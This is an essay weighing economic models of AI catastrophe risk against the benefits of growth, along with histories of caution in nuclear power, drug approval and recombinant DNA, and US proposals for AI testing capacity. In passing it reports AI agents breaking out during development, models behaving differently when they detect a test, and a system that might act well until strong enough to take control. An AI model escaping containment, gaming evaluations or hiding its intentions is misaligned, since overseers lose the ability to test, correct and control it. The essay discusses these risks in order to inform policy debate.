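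Jones's own limits are lower, partly because people would get richer without AI too. When he compares an AI that delivers infinite consumption at once with ordinary growth of 2% a year, the 14.3% limit halves to 7.1%, and the limit for a parameter of 3 falls to 2.6%. But under logarithmic utility, any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this result unappealing, and it is a good reason to distrust logarithmic utility here.

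Economists have estimated the parameter from ordinary behaviour such as saving, mostly at between 1 and 2. At 1.5, the simplified gamble is worth taking up to a risk of 22%. But nobody has observed people choosing between their present life and one 55 times richer, so applying these estimates to AI means extrapolating far beyond the behaviour they are based on.

Medical gains change the results more than income gains do. Jones calculates that if AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable one-off risk from an AI that brings 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to 29% with a parameter of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with a parameter of 3. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, and they directly offset the chance of dying in a catastrophe. A progress advocate who wants to justify risk should therefore emphasize cures, and an AI risk advocate should ask whether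 those cures depend on the most dangerous systems.

Assuming a single planner also hides a conflict between rich and poor. With a risk-aversion parameter of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at two and a half years of their own consumption. Under Jones's rule, they should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while the average American should accept no more than 1.7%.

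### How much to spend on making AI safer

Jones then asked how much people should pay to reduce the danger, which needn't involve slowing AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he again values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, this comes to about 5% of GDP a year, assuming the spending is effective. Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

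His fuller model allows for less effective safety spending. In most of the cases he tried, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was still justified, even with no weight on future generations. The post *preventing the terminator scenario* on the investment blog Klement on Investing reports that optimal spending in his model is 5.9% of GDP a year in one case where safety measures are less effective, and 29.5% in one that values future generations.

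Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, reach a similar conclusion using ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They argue that the benefits to people alive now are enough to justify governments spending much more on preventing catastrophes. They also think the argument from future generations would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation, so democratic governments can't base policy on it.

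This is a promising basis for a joint agenda, because a progress advocate can accept it without becoming a longtermist or wanting AI to go slower. But the amount worth spending depends on the risk. Someone who puts the danger at 0.01% instead of 1% should pay at most $50 a year, not $5,000. It also depends on whether spending can reduce the risk. In his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praised Jones's boldness but noted "huge uncertainty" about the parameters. Unlike vaccines, AI safety research has no record from which to estimate how much risk an extra billion dollars removes.

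### Whether growth buys safety

In the models discussed so far, AI is the only source of danger and switching it off is safe. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner drop these assumptions in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), arguing that if existing technology is already dangerous, slowing technological progress can leave people exposed to it for longer. Progress advocates like the argument, although Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism, both closely tied to the AI risk movement, supported the work.

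In the first step of the argument, the yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. Humanity's chance of long-term survival depends on the total risk, which is the yearly risk added up over all future years:

chance of survival = e^(−total risk)

Suppose, to simplify, that humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage with a 0.1% risk of disaster each year. If the stage lasts 100 years, the chance of disaster is about 9.5%. If faster progress cuts it to 50 years, the chance is about 4.9%. If humanity stops in this stage permanently, disaster is eventually certain. If technology never becomes safe, disaster is eventually certain at any speed, so going faster does no harm in that case. As long as more technology does eventually bring safety, going faster reduces the total risk, even if the yearly risk rises for a while.

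The second step explains why the risk might fall. Richer societies can afford to give up more consumption for safety, so the planner chooses x, the share of potential consumption that people actually enjoy. The rest goes on safety measures, or on forgoing dangerous products:

consumption = technology × x

yearly risk = constant × technology^α × x^β

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α, which means that risk would fall if people kept their consumption fixed and put all the gains from new technology into safety. They also assume that better technology makes life more dangerous unless people spend more on safety, so the result doesn't come from assuming that technology is harmless.

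When people are poor, the planner sets x to 1 and spends nothing on safety, because consumption matters too much to give up. Risk then rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their well-being and there is a better future to protect, so the planner cuts x to spend more on safety, and risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution. In an essay that Marginal Revolution quoted in *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), Aschenbrenner wrote that people who get richer sooner "value life more sooner", and so pay for safety sooner.

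Long-term survival is possible in this model only if the risk-aversion parameter is above 1. Below that, people value extra consumption too much to drive the risk towards zero. High risk aversion therefore makes Jones's planner cautious about AI but supports Trammell and Aschenbrenner's optimism about growth.

In their simulation, the parameter is 1.5 and the yearly risk today is 0.1%. The risk starts to fall about 25 years from now, and the chance of long-term survival is roughly 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology cuts out the next ten years of risk, but raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. A one-off extinction risk of just over 1% from the jump would cancel that gain. Many AI risk advocates put the danger from AI far higher.

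### Where the growth argument is weakest

AI risk advocates mostly fear the arrival of new systems, not the years spent living with old ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk and treat it separately. In their model, the yearly risk depends on the speed of technological change raised to a power. Without any safety policy, faster change lowers total risk if that power is below 1, leaves it the same if the power is 1, and raises it if the power is above 1. So speed is harmful if introducing two new systems at once is more dangerous than introducing them one after the other. Jones's AI model corresponds to a power of 1.

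A good safety policy makes speed less harmful. With the values from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main simulation, once people are spending on safety, a brief acceleration still lowers total risk unless the power is above 5. But this result depends on the assumption that one safety measure can cover many dangers. Testing wastewater for viruses works that way, since it protects against every laboratory in the area, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. AI safety involves both kinds of measure. One good method for detecting deception might work on many AI models, but researchers still have to test each one, which takes time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster development could raise risk in other plausible economic models.

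They also assume that all technology speeds up together. An AI boom that outpaces vaccines and regulators doesn't fit this assumption. In one of their examples, speeding up dangerous technology while safety measures stay on a fixed timetable reduces the chance of survival to zero. This is close to the argument for differential technological development.

Real governments also don't behave like the planner. In 2019, under a forum post about Aschenbrenner's first draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter called Carl objected that countries build dangerous technology because they fear conquest by rivals, and that this fear doesn't go away when they get richer. AI developers and governments give much the same reason for not slowing down. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner raise another problem in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). Once AI systems run the economy, their values may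 already be fixed, and they might not recognise that growth brings danger, so extra wealth would not lead to extra safety.

Actual spending suggests these objections have some force. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent only about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk as of 2020. They think the estimate leaves out a lot, such as the cost of existing regulation, but 1% of GDP in the United States alone would be around $300 billion.

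Writers who favour growth sometimes leave out these qualifications. The newsletter Faster, Please! cited the work under the headline *AI acceleration: the solution to AI risk*. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, however, say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies, and that their work doesn't support Andreessen's manifesto if the manifesto means people should never give up much consumption for safety. In the December 2025 version, they conclude that the safest rate of growth is "typically positive and may easily be high". Stagnation is therefore not the safest course in most of their cases, but growth can still be too fast.

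### Speeding up science when some discoveries are dangerous

Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, asks whether society should still want more science if it also helps people to make biological weapons. His model in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) has nine parameters. Science raises incomes and improves health, but at some point it also opens a "time of perils", in which new biological capabilities make disasters more likely. Speeding up science brings the benefits forward, and it may also bring forward the start of the danger. The calculation is roughly

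value of faster science = income and health gains that arrive sooner − harm from dangers that arrive sooner

Clancy estimates the danger using a forecasting tournament on existential risk, in which specialists and skilled general forecasters gave probabilities for various disasters. Leaving extinction aside, he finds that the benefits of more science comfortably exceed the harm. When he includes extinction, the answer depends on which group's forecasts he uses and on how much weight he gives the distant future.

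Clancy's starting point differs from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's on whether the dangerous period will end. If it never ends, entering it a year earlier adds a year of danger. If further science eventually ends it, society may want to get through it faster, a case Clancy discusses as "racing to safety". The two models can therefore lead to different recommendations for the same level of danger today, depending on whether that danger is expected to pass.

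Clancy's model suits progress studies well because it covers the general science funding that the movement wants to increase. It applies less well to AI because few of its measured benefits come from building the most capable AI systems, and the main danger in the model comes from human attackers, not AI systems acting on their own.

### What a year's delay costs people alive now

Bostrom, who did much to make existential risk a subject of academic study, surprised many of his readers with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has long warned about AI risk, wrote in *full speed ahead* that the work "came as a bit of a shock".

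Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would reduce everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies about 1,400 more years. Launching at once therefore increases life expectancy if

(1 − extinction risk) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. These limits are much higher than Jones's because Bostrom begins by treating the thousandth extra year as just as valuable as the first.

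Bostrom recognises that there are options besides launching now or never, so he also asks how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a delay of eight months. If it starts at 50%, the delay is about nine years. Discounting the future by 3% a year lengthens the eight-month delay to 2.6 years, because centuries of extra life then count for less.

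Bostrom advises moving quickly until the technology exists and then being ready to pause briefly before using it widely, because researchers will probably learn more about safety once they have the actual system to study. This pause, usually lasting months or a few years, partly matches what AI risk advocates want. But many of them also want to slow development before that point, which he would often speed up.

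### A simplified example: one year of delay

Around 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of everyone alive. If advanced AI would prevent nearly all of these deaths, but a failed launch would kill everyone, a year's delay would mean the deaths of about 0.75% of the people now alive. For them, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the extinction risk by at least about 0.75 percentage points. A cut from 10% to 9% would be enough, but a cut to 9.5% would not. If AI would prevent only half of the deaths, the required cut would be about 0.4 points.

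Bostrom's model requires a much larger cut of up to 2.4 points, because he converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% yearly chance of dying. This is more than three times the share of people who die each year, so it exaggerates the harm of a short delay. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, changing the 2.5% to 0.75% lengthens the delay his formula gives from eight months to about 11 years. The right answer is a few years shorter than 11, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they get older.

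Counting future people lowers the bar further, because extinction would prevent them from living at all, while a year's delay costs them very little. About 130 million babies are born each year. If births continue at that rate and each future life counts as much as a present one, the bar for a year's delay becomes:

| Future births counted | Future people per person now alive | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
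|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.75 points |
| Next 100 years | 1.6 | 0.29 points |
| Next 1,000 years | 16 | 0.045 points |
| Next million years | 16,000 | 0.00005 points |

Discounting limits this effect. If the planner discounts future births by 3% a year, even an endless future lowers the bar only to about 0.5 points.

Other dangers also limit the case for delay. A safe superintelligence might protect humanity from nuclear war and engineered pandemics, in which case delay also puts future people at risk. If those dangers pose a risk of 0.1% a year, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume for existential risk today, they add about 0.1 points to every row of the table. The bar then never falls below 0.1 points, however many future people the planner counts. Someone who thinks the other dangers are tiny will accept a long delay for almost any gain in safety.

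Jones finds a case where a planner who cares more about the future is less cautious about AI. If AI halves the death rate and the planner hardly discounts the future, the acceptable extinction risk rises above 90%, because every later generation also lives longer. But Jones compares using AI now with never using it. If people can wait and still get the same medical advances, future generations lose almost nothing from the delay. So the result is a stronger argument against a permanent ban than against a pause.

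Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added the option of pausing to Jones's model. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his table of optimal pauses. The corrected code shows that some pauses are worthwhile. Even with simple equations, the best length of a pause is easy to get wrong.

### What the two sides dispute, and what nobody has measured

Some of the numbers in these models have evidence behind them, but the ones that decide whether to slow AI mostly don't.

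| Input | Values in the models | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a year of life | Four to six times a year's consumption | Valuations that policymakers use for small risks of death |
| Risk-aversion parameter | 1 to 3 | Estimates from everyday behaviour, none from gains as large as 55-fold |
| Yearly risk of catastrophe | 0.1% in general; 1% or 2% from AI | A common assumption for the first; Jones invented the others |
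| Effect of AI on death rates | Halved, or cut to that of a healthy 20-year-old | None |
| How much a year of safety work reduces risk | Between nothing and 99% | None |

Both movements could accept the official value of a life, and both have members who would reject discounting future people. They disagree most about the last three rows of the table, and about whether the danger comes from new systems arriving or from the technology people already have. Progress advocates tend to expect great medical benefits and worry about stagnation, while AI risk advocates tend to expect AI itself to pose a large danger that careful work can reduce.

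On some questions, the models' results support neither side. If the risk from new technology grows in proportion to the speed of change and safety policy stays the same, speed doesn't change the total risk. Faster growth improves safety only if governments spend more on safety as they get richer, and a delay helps only if someone uses it to make AI safer. A company that slows down for a year without learning anything postpones the same risk, along with any cures.

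The most important missing number is therefore how much safer AI would become during a delay. Lifland's group and the AI companies disagree about how quickly safety work could go. If the risk is 20% and a year's work would remove a tenth of it, the risk would fall by two percentage points, enough to justify waiting under the simplified rule even if the planner counts only people now alive. If a year's work would remove only a hundredth of it, the risk would fall by 0.2 points, and the decision would depend on how many future people the planner counts and how dangerous the world would be without superintelligence.

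## What past technologies show about caution

Nobody has measured how much safer a year's delay would make AI, so people on both sides argue from technologies that earlier generations handled cautiously. Progress writers often cite nuclear power. People who want more caution cite thalidomide, or the biologists who paused their own experiments in 1974. How well a case carries over to AI depends on whether people could undo the harm, whether they could measure the danger before the technology was widely used, and who bore the burden of the delay.

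### Nuclear power and deaths from coal

A terawatt-hour of electricity is about what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. If they get it from coal, about 25 of them die early each year, mostly from air pollution, according to Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* If they get it from nuclear reactors, about one person dies every 33 years. The nuclear figure includes 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima, where nearly all the deaths were linked to the evacuation rather than radiation. Some estimates for Chernobyl are much higher, but even if reactors had killed a hundred times as many people, they would be about as deadly as gas and still almost nine times safer than coal.

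Closing reactors can kill people when coal takes their place. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany shut almost half its reactors at once and scheduled the rest for closure. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimates the cost at €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quoted higher figures from an earlier draft of the paper, about $12 billion and 1,100 deaths a year. Even with the lower figures, the paper concludes that officials would have to greatly overestimate the danger of an accident to justify the closures.

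In Japan, electricity prices rose after the Fukushima accident and people heated their homes less. The Cato Institute cites an estimate that this caused 1,280 extra deaths in the 21 largest cities between 2011 and 2014, compared with 130 deaths that radiation will eventually cause.

The largest numbers in this debate deserve more suspicion. Alex Tabarrok, who writes Marginal Revolution with Cowen, says in the blog's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) that Chernobyl ended reactor construction in the United States. The paper he was discussing estimates 389 fewer plants worldwide and 318 million years of life lost in democracies, 141 million of them American, according to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*. These figures come from projecting forward the pre-1986 growth in reactor building.

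The American part of that trend was already ending. Davis (2011) reports in *Prospects for Nuclear Power* that the United States had 54 working reactors in 1974 and another 197 on order. Orders then collapsed, and utilities finished fewer than half of those 197. Every reactor operating in 2011, including those that opened in the 1980s, had been ordered before 1974, so much of the American loss would have happened without Chernobyl.

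### Why American reactors became so expensive

In the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, Ted Nordhaus blames regulation for two jumps in the cost of building nuclear reactors. In 1971 a court ruled that regulators had to review the environmental effects of new reactors much more thoroughly. Regulators stopped licensing for two years and rewrote their rules, and reactors finished afterwards took over two years longer to build and cost about 25% more. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, giving the two million people living nearby an average radiation dose of about a sixth of a chest X-ray. Regulators halted licensing again and imposed hundreds of new requirements, including on half-built plants. The median plant under construction at the time cost 2.8 times as much as earlier ones.

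Nordhaus took the 2.8 from a dataset of 349 reactors he compiled with Jessica Lovering and Arthur Yip for *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016). Roger Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, uses the same data, with a separate source for China, to argue that costs didn't have to rise. The figures below are in 2010 dollars per kilowatt of capacity and exclude interest.

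| Country | Earlier reactors | Later reactors |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About 1,000 (1960s) | Nearly 11,000 (finished after 1979) |
| Japan | 1,300–2,400 (begun up to the late 1970s) | 2,200–5,700 (begun from the 1980s to 2004) |
| South Korea | 3,500 (begun 1972) | 1,760–2,060 (begun 2008–2013) |
| China | 5,180 (begun 1987) | 1,300 (most recent) |

The Asian figures are the weak part of this comparison, because hardly anyone independent has checked them. Leaving out interest also makes slow projects look cheaper than they were. But the gap between the United States and everyone else is too big for bad accounting to explain fully.

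It is harder to say how much of the American rise came from safety rules. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings made up 72% of the increase in a standard plant's cost between 1976 and 1987. It also found that direct interference for safety, such as inspectors stopping work, explained about 30% of the increase in the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete shell round the reactor, from 1976 to 2017. The Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) applies this 30% to the whole plant between 1976 and 1988, but the estimate covers only the containment building. The full effect of safety rules could also be larger than 30%, since they shaped the designs and probably lowered the morale of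 workers who had to tear out finished work.

Other causes also contributed. Davis lists inflation, which forced utilities to ask for price rises and brought scrutiny of their spending, along with lawsuits by local communities and, much later, cheap natural gas. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose within each of the four most common American designs, so the variety of designs, which many people blame, doesn't fully explain the increase. In three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. Repeating a design wasn't enough to lower costs when the rules, the site and the workforce kept changing.

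Some of the rules were also a response to ignorance. The Institute for Progress concedes that designers had not considered earthquakes until a company proposed a reactor near the San Andreas fault, and that they badly misjudged the odds of a meltdown. People could not measure the danger well in advance, and regulators learned as they went. They made the lessons far more expensive to adopt by applying them to plants already under construction.

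This caution hurt electricity customers and people who breathed coal smoke, few of whom knew it. Collier, who is on the worried side of the AI debate, takes the case as a warning. In her dialogue with Crawford, she traces the public's fear to reasonable worries about nuclear weapons and fallout from tests, and says of raising the alarm about real risks that "it's hard to control the magnitude of the response." She can easily imagine AI risk advocates making the same mistake.

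### Drugs that arrived too early and too late

A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. About 10,000 babies were born with severe defects before the company withdrew it in 1961. The United States escaped most of the harm because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept refusing to approve the drug on the evidence supplied. She was concerned about reports of nerve damage in adults before anyone announced a link to birth defects. A general habit of asking for evidence protected people from a danger that nobody had predicted.

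Congress responded in 1962 with a law requiring companies to prove that new drugs work, and critics have since tried to measure the harm done by slower approval. The best natural experiment came in 1992, when another law let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. In a 2008 cost-benefit analysis, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster approvals were worth 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. The first range is economic gains converted into years of life, not a count of patients saved. Still, the estimates suggest that the FDA had been too slow and could speed up without dropping its standard of proof.

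Patients who die waiting for a drug rarely know it exists, but everyone can see a child injured by a drug. Officials therefore have good reason to fear approving a bad drug more than delaying a good one. An AI regulator would face the same pressure if AI's main benefits were cures that had not yet arrived.

Drug regulators, however, have an advantage that AI regulators would lack. They can require trials on a few thousand volunteers, and any harm is limited to the people who take the drug. An AI model may behave differently when it can detect a test, and approval before release would not prevent accidents during development, which is when OpenAI's agents broke out in July 2026.

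### The seven-month pause in genetic engineering

In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes tumours to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg had not planned to put the combined DNA into living bacteria, but a colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the tumour genes might get into *E. coli* anyway and endanger laboratory workers. Berg couldn't be certain that his staff were safe, so he put off further work. By the summer of 1973 other researchers had made such experiments much easier.

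Berg and several colleagues then published a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974, asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until they had assessed the hazards. Many protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone complied.

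The pause lasted seven months and ended with a conference at Asilomar, California, on 24–27 February 1975 (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). About 150 scientists attended and decided, though not unanimously, to resume the research under strict rules. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed Berg's letter but voted against the organisers' document. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for most of the research, issued detailed guidelines in July 1976. The more dangerous an experiment looked, the more containment it needed, up to airlocks and showers on the way out. Some experiments also had to use bacteria so weakened that only one in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory.

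The guidelines included a procedure for changing them, and officials relaxed them within a few years as scientists found little danger. Katja Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that few constraints remained by 2015. Although she was looking for precedents for AI safety work, she judges that the dangers were "close to non-existent". She also points out that a small chance of a large disaster can justify precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.

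People disagree about what the scientists achieved. Berg believes their openness won public trust and helped the field advance. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) found that the local rules that followed around Boston helped the biotechnology industry operate there. The area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. *Scientific slop*, a 2026 article on AI and genomics, gives a harsher account, in which biologists who wanted to protect their freedom dominated the meeting and abandoned most restrictions within a decade as competition grew.

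Grace's explanation for the loosening seems better, because the participants had said from the start that they expected to relax the rules as they learned more, and no harm appeared. Competition may have led them to relax the rules sooner.

Even this pause had a downside. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that at an earlier meeting, in 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that safety measures would delay the control of cancer and that "it behooves us to accept some risk". The delay would have harmed future cancer patients, but only slightly, because the pause lasted seven months.

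A similar pause would be much harder to arrange for AI. Grace thinks that the cooperation of funders, the size of the field, and the fear of lawsuits and legislation all mattered at Asilomar. Biologists who broke the rules risked losing the grants that kept their laboratories open, but AI companies raise their own money and compete with each other and with foreign rivals. One difference Grace noted between the two cases has shrunk, though, which makes Asilomar a more relevant precedent. In 2015 AI researchers rarely led efforts on AI risk, but by July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter on slowing development.

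### Boilers and aircraft

Steam boilers and aircraft are the best examples of safety work that helped a technology spread. Exploding boilers killed thousands of people on American steamboats in the first half of the 19th century. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852, which required pressure tests, federal inspections and licensed engineers. Deaths then fell. Insurers later inspected factory boilers because they had to pay for the ones that burst.

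Early aviation companies went further and lobbied for the 1926 federal law that licensed pilots and certified aircraft, because few customers would board planes with a reputation for crashing. Investigators have since published the causes of accidents, and manufacturers and regulators have changed designs and training in response. Deaths per passenger-kilometre have fallen by more than 90% since 1970, while traffic has grown many times over.

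In both industries, accidents were common enough to learn from and small enough to survive, and careless companies lost customers. AI developers have similar reasons to prevent everyday failures such as faulty code or leaked data. Those reasons are weaker for a disaster that would mostly harm people who aren't customers, or that would leave no company to sue.

### Whether temporary rules become permanent

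The temporary halts in these cases ended, but the requirements that officials wrote during the nuclear halts lasted. This supports a narrower claim than the one progress advocates often make, that emergency measures never go away. American regulators lifted both of their halts on reactor licensing, and the geneticists ended theirs within a year. Pielke notes that the rule allowing regulators to impose changes on nuclear plants under construction is still in force. In 2009 regulators made Westinghouse redesign a reactor's containment to withstand an aircraft strike, seven years after the company had applied for approval. The United States also banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise, and kept the ban for more than half a century.

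The rules on recombinant DNA loosened partly because the scientists who wrote them also wanted to do the experiments, so unnecessary precautions slowed their own work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the opposite incentives, since Congress set it up in 1974 partly to separate regulating reactors from promoting them. The public blames its officials for an accident, but not for deaths from a coal plant that a utility built instead of a reactor. However, *Scientific slop* objects that regulators who share the industry's interests may relax the rules too readily. This problem is acute when AI companies write their own safety standards.

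A rule is easier to remove if it includes an expiry date or specifies what evidence would justify relaxing it. In *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies* (2021), Crawford accepted short moratoria of this kind, citing gene safety as a field where one had made sense. But an expiry date helps only if people can tell by then whether the danger has passed. Biologists could test whether engineered bacteria survived outside the laboratory, but no comparable experiment shows that an AI system more capable than its overseers will stay under control.

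### When the first large error is final

AI risk advocates think these precedents mislead because in each case people could still act on what they learned from failure. Steamboat designers learned from explosions, and reactor designers from Three Mile Island. Thalidomide did its victims permanent harm, but doctors and legislators could still prevent a repeat. If an AI system took control away from people, nobody could apply the lesson.

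In an example from Grace's study, engineered organisms escape from laboratories about once a month, and better procedures halve the rate. If the organisms cause stomach aches, the procedures halve the problem, but if a single escape would destroy civilisation, they delay the disaster by about a month. Many of the measures that worked for boilers and aircraft likewise made accidents rarer without ruling them out.

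Delay also does irreversible harm, because some people die waiting for a cure. But a society can correct too much caution, as the United States did when it hired more drug reviewers, and it can't correct the loss of control over its own future. This asymmetry justifies accepting some harm from delay. How much depends on the chance of losing control, as in the economists' break-even calculations, and we can't estimate that chance from history.

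Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the premise. They expect AI to spread slowly enough for people to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they warn that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be ordinary.

The disagreement is about whether AI will fail in small ways before it fails in a large one. OpenAI's July break-in is some evidence that it will, since the agents misbehaved while people could still stop them and study the failure. AI risk advocates reply that a more capable system might behave well until it was strong enough that it no longer had to. If they are right, a long record of safe operation would be good evidence about current AI systems but much weaker evidence about the next ones.

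### What hand-picked cases can't show

These histories are good evidence of how particular measures work, which is useful to someone designing AI rules. American reactors show that changing requirements halfway through a project is very expensive, and Asilomar shows that a funder can get scientists to keep to a voluntary pause. But people chose these cases after seeing how they ended, so they are poor evidence of how often caution succeeds. Grace admits that the actions she studied looked effective partly because people remember the important ones. Michigan Public (2025), covering Asilomar's 50th anniversary, quoted a description of it as "this mythical sort of event" that people invoke in all sorts of ways.

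To estimate how often caution is worthwhile, researchers would need a list of every technology that experts warned about, whatever the outcome. They would then have to work out what would have happened without the precautions. This is hardest where caution succeeded, because a prevented disaster looks the same as one that was never going to happen.

Even a complete list would leave out the outcome that people worried about AI risk fear most, because only survivors can compile it. If humanity had developed 50 technologies, each with a 1% chance of ending civilisation, it would have had about a 60% chance of surviving them all. If it did survive, its historians would find no such catastrophe in the record.

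## Proposals on government expertise and science funding

The US government was able to keep thalidomide off the market because it employed Frances Kelsey, who could judge the manufacturer's evidence. Few American officials are in a position to judge an AI company's evidence. Both movements want to change this, and both want public money for AI safety research and for defences against pandemics and cyberattacks. Their proposals overlap more here than anywhere else in AI policy, so this is where a stable joint agenda, if one exists, should be easiest to find.

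### Five criteria and 23 recommendations

The most detailed list is in the August 2026 report on automated AI research from the Institute for Progress, which answers the July letter from AI company employees. Its researchers concede that the danger is hard to measure, so they looked for policies that governments would be glad of either way. They set five criteria for a policy:

1. It should deal only with AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
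2. It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably speed it up.
3. It should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its dangers never arrive.
4. It should not put the more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. It should not create a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

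Progress advocates will like the protection for existing products and the wariness about regulators. AI risk advocates will like the rule about cautious companies, since a company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals that don't. But none of the criteria concerns how much a policy would reduce the danger, so a measure could meet all five and still be much too weak.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues presented the resulting list, which covers seven areas, to readers of the economist Noah Smith's blog.

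| Area | Recommendations | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | More public information about AI doing AI research; laws on incident reports and whistleblowers |
| State capacity | 3 | A larger testing agency, clear roles for other agencies, better intelligence on foreign AI |
| Risk management | 1 | Guidelines for what to do if AI capabilities suddenly jump |
| Verification | 6 | Technology for checking how others use their AI chips |
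| Resilience | 2 | Better cyber and pandemic defences |
| America's lead over China | 7 | Chip controls, protection against theft of models, electricity, data centres |
| International cooperation | 2 | Joint work with China and with other countries' AI institutes |

### A larger testing agency

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government body that evaluates advanced AI. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, and began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute.

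In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model far better than its predecessors at carrying out cyberattacks on its own. A separate Institute for Progress paper on CAISI's budget describes the government's hurried response. The White House put together a task force within days, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to the model.

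To work out what would have prevented this, the paper's authors went through the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan gives to CAISI and estimated how many people each would need. They arrived at 184 staff and $84 million a year, about three-quarters of it for the staff themselves:

184 staff × $350,000 ≈ $64 million

plus 10% for overheads ≈ $71 million

plus 10% for contracts and 8% for computing power ≈ $84 million

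The $350,000 covers a salary of about $195,000, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and the other costs of employing someone. Computing power comes to less than $6 million a year, which looks low for an agency that has to test AI systems on long tasks. The Institute for Progress treats the total as a minimum and expects a real response to automated research to take substantially more.

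Other groups have reached similar figures from different starting points. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, suggested $50–100 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates the need at $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up high-security computing facilities for testing catastrophic risks.

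| Proposal or decision | Money for CAISI each year |
|---|---|
| Congress's appropriation for 2026 | Up to $10 million |
| House Science Committee's bill | $20 million |
| Institute for Progress, minimal version | $26 million |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million |
| America First Policy Institute | $50–100 million |
| Federation of American Scientists | $67–155 million, plus set-up costs |
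| Institute for Progress, full version | At least $84 million |

The Institute for Progress thinks that CAISI's independence and access matter more than its size. Under its plan, CAISI staff would work inside the leading AI companies, where they could learn about major projects and about models the companies use only internally. This resembles the bank supervision that Ball prefers to product approval. CAISI would also coordinate outside testers, advise on export controls, and pay companies for priority safety work, for instance by subsidising computing power for their alignment teams. Paying companies that it also judges would give CAISI a reason to report that the safety teams it funds are doing well.

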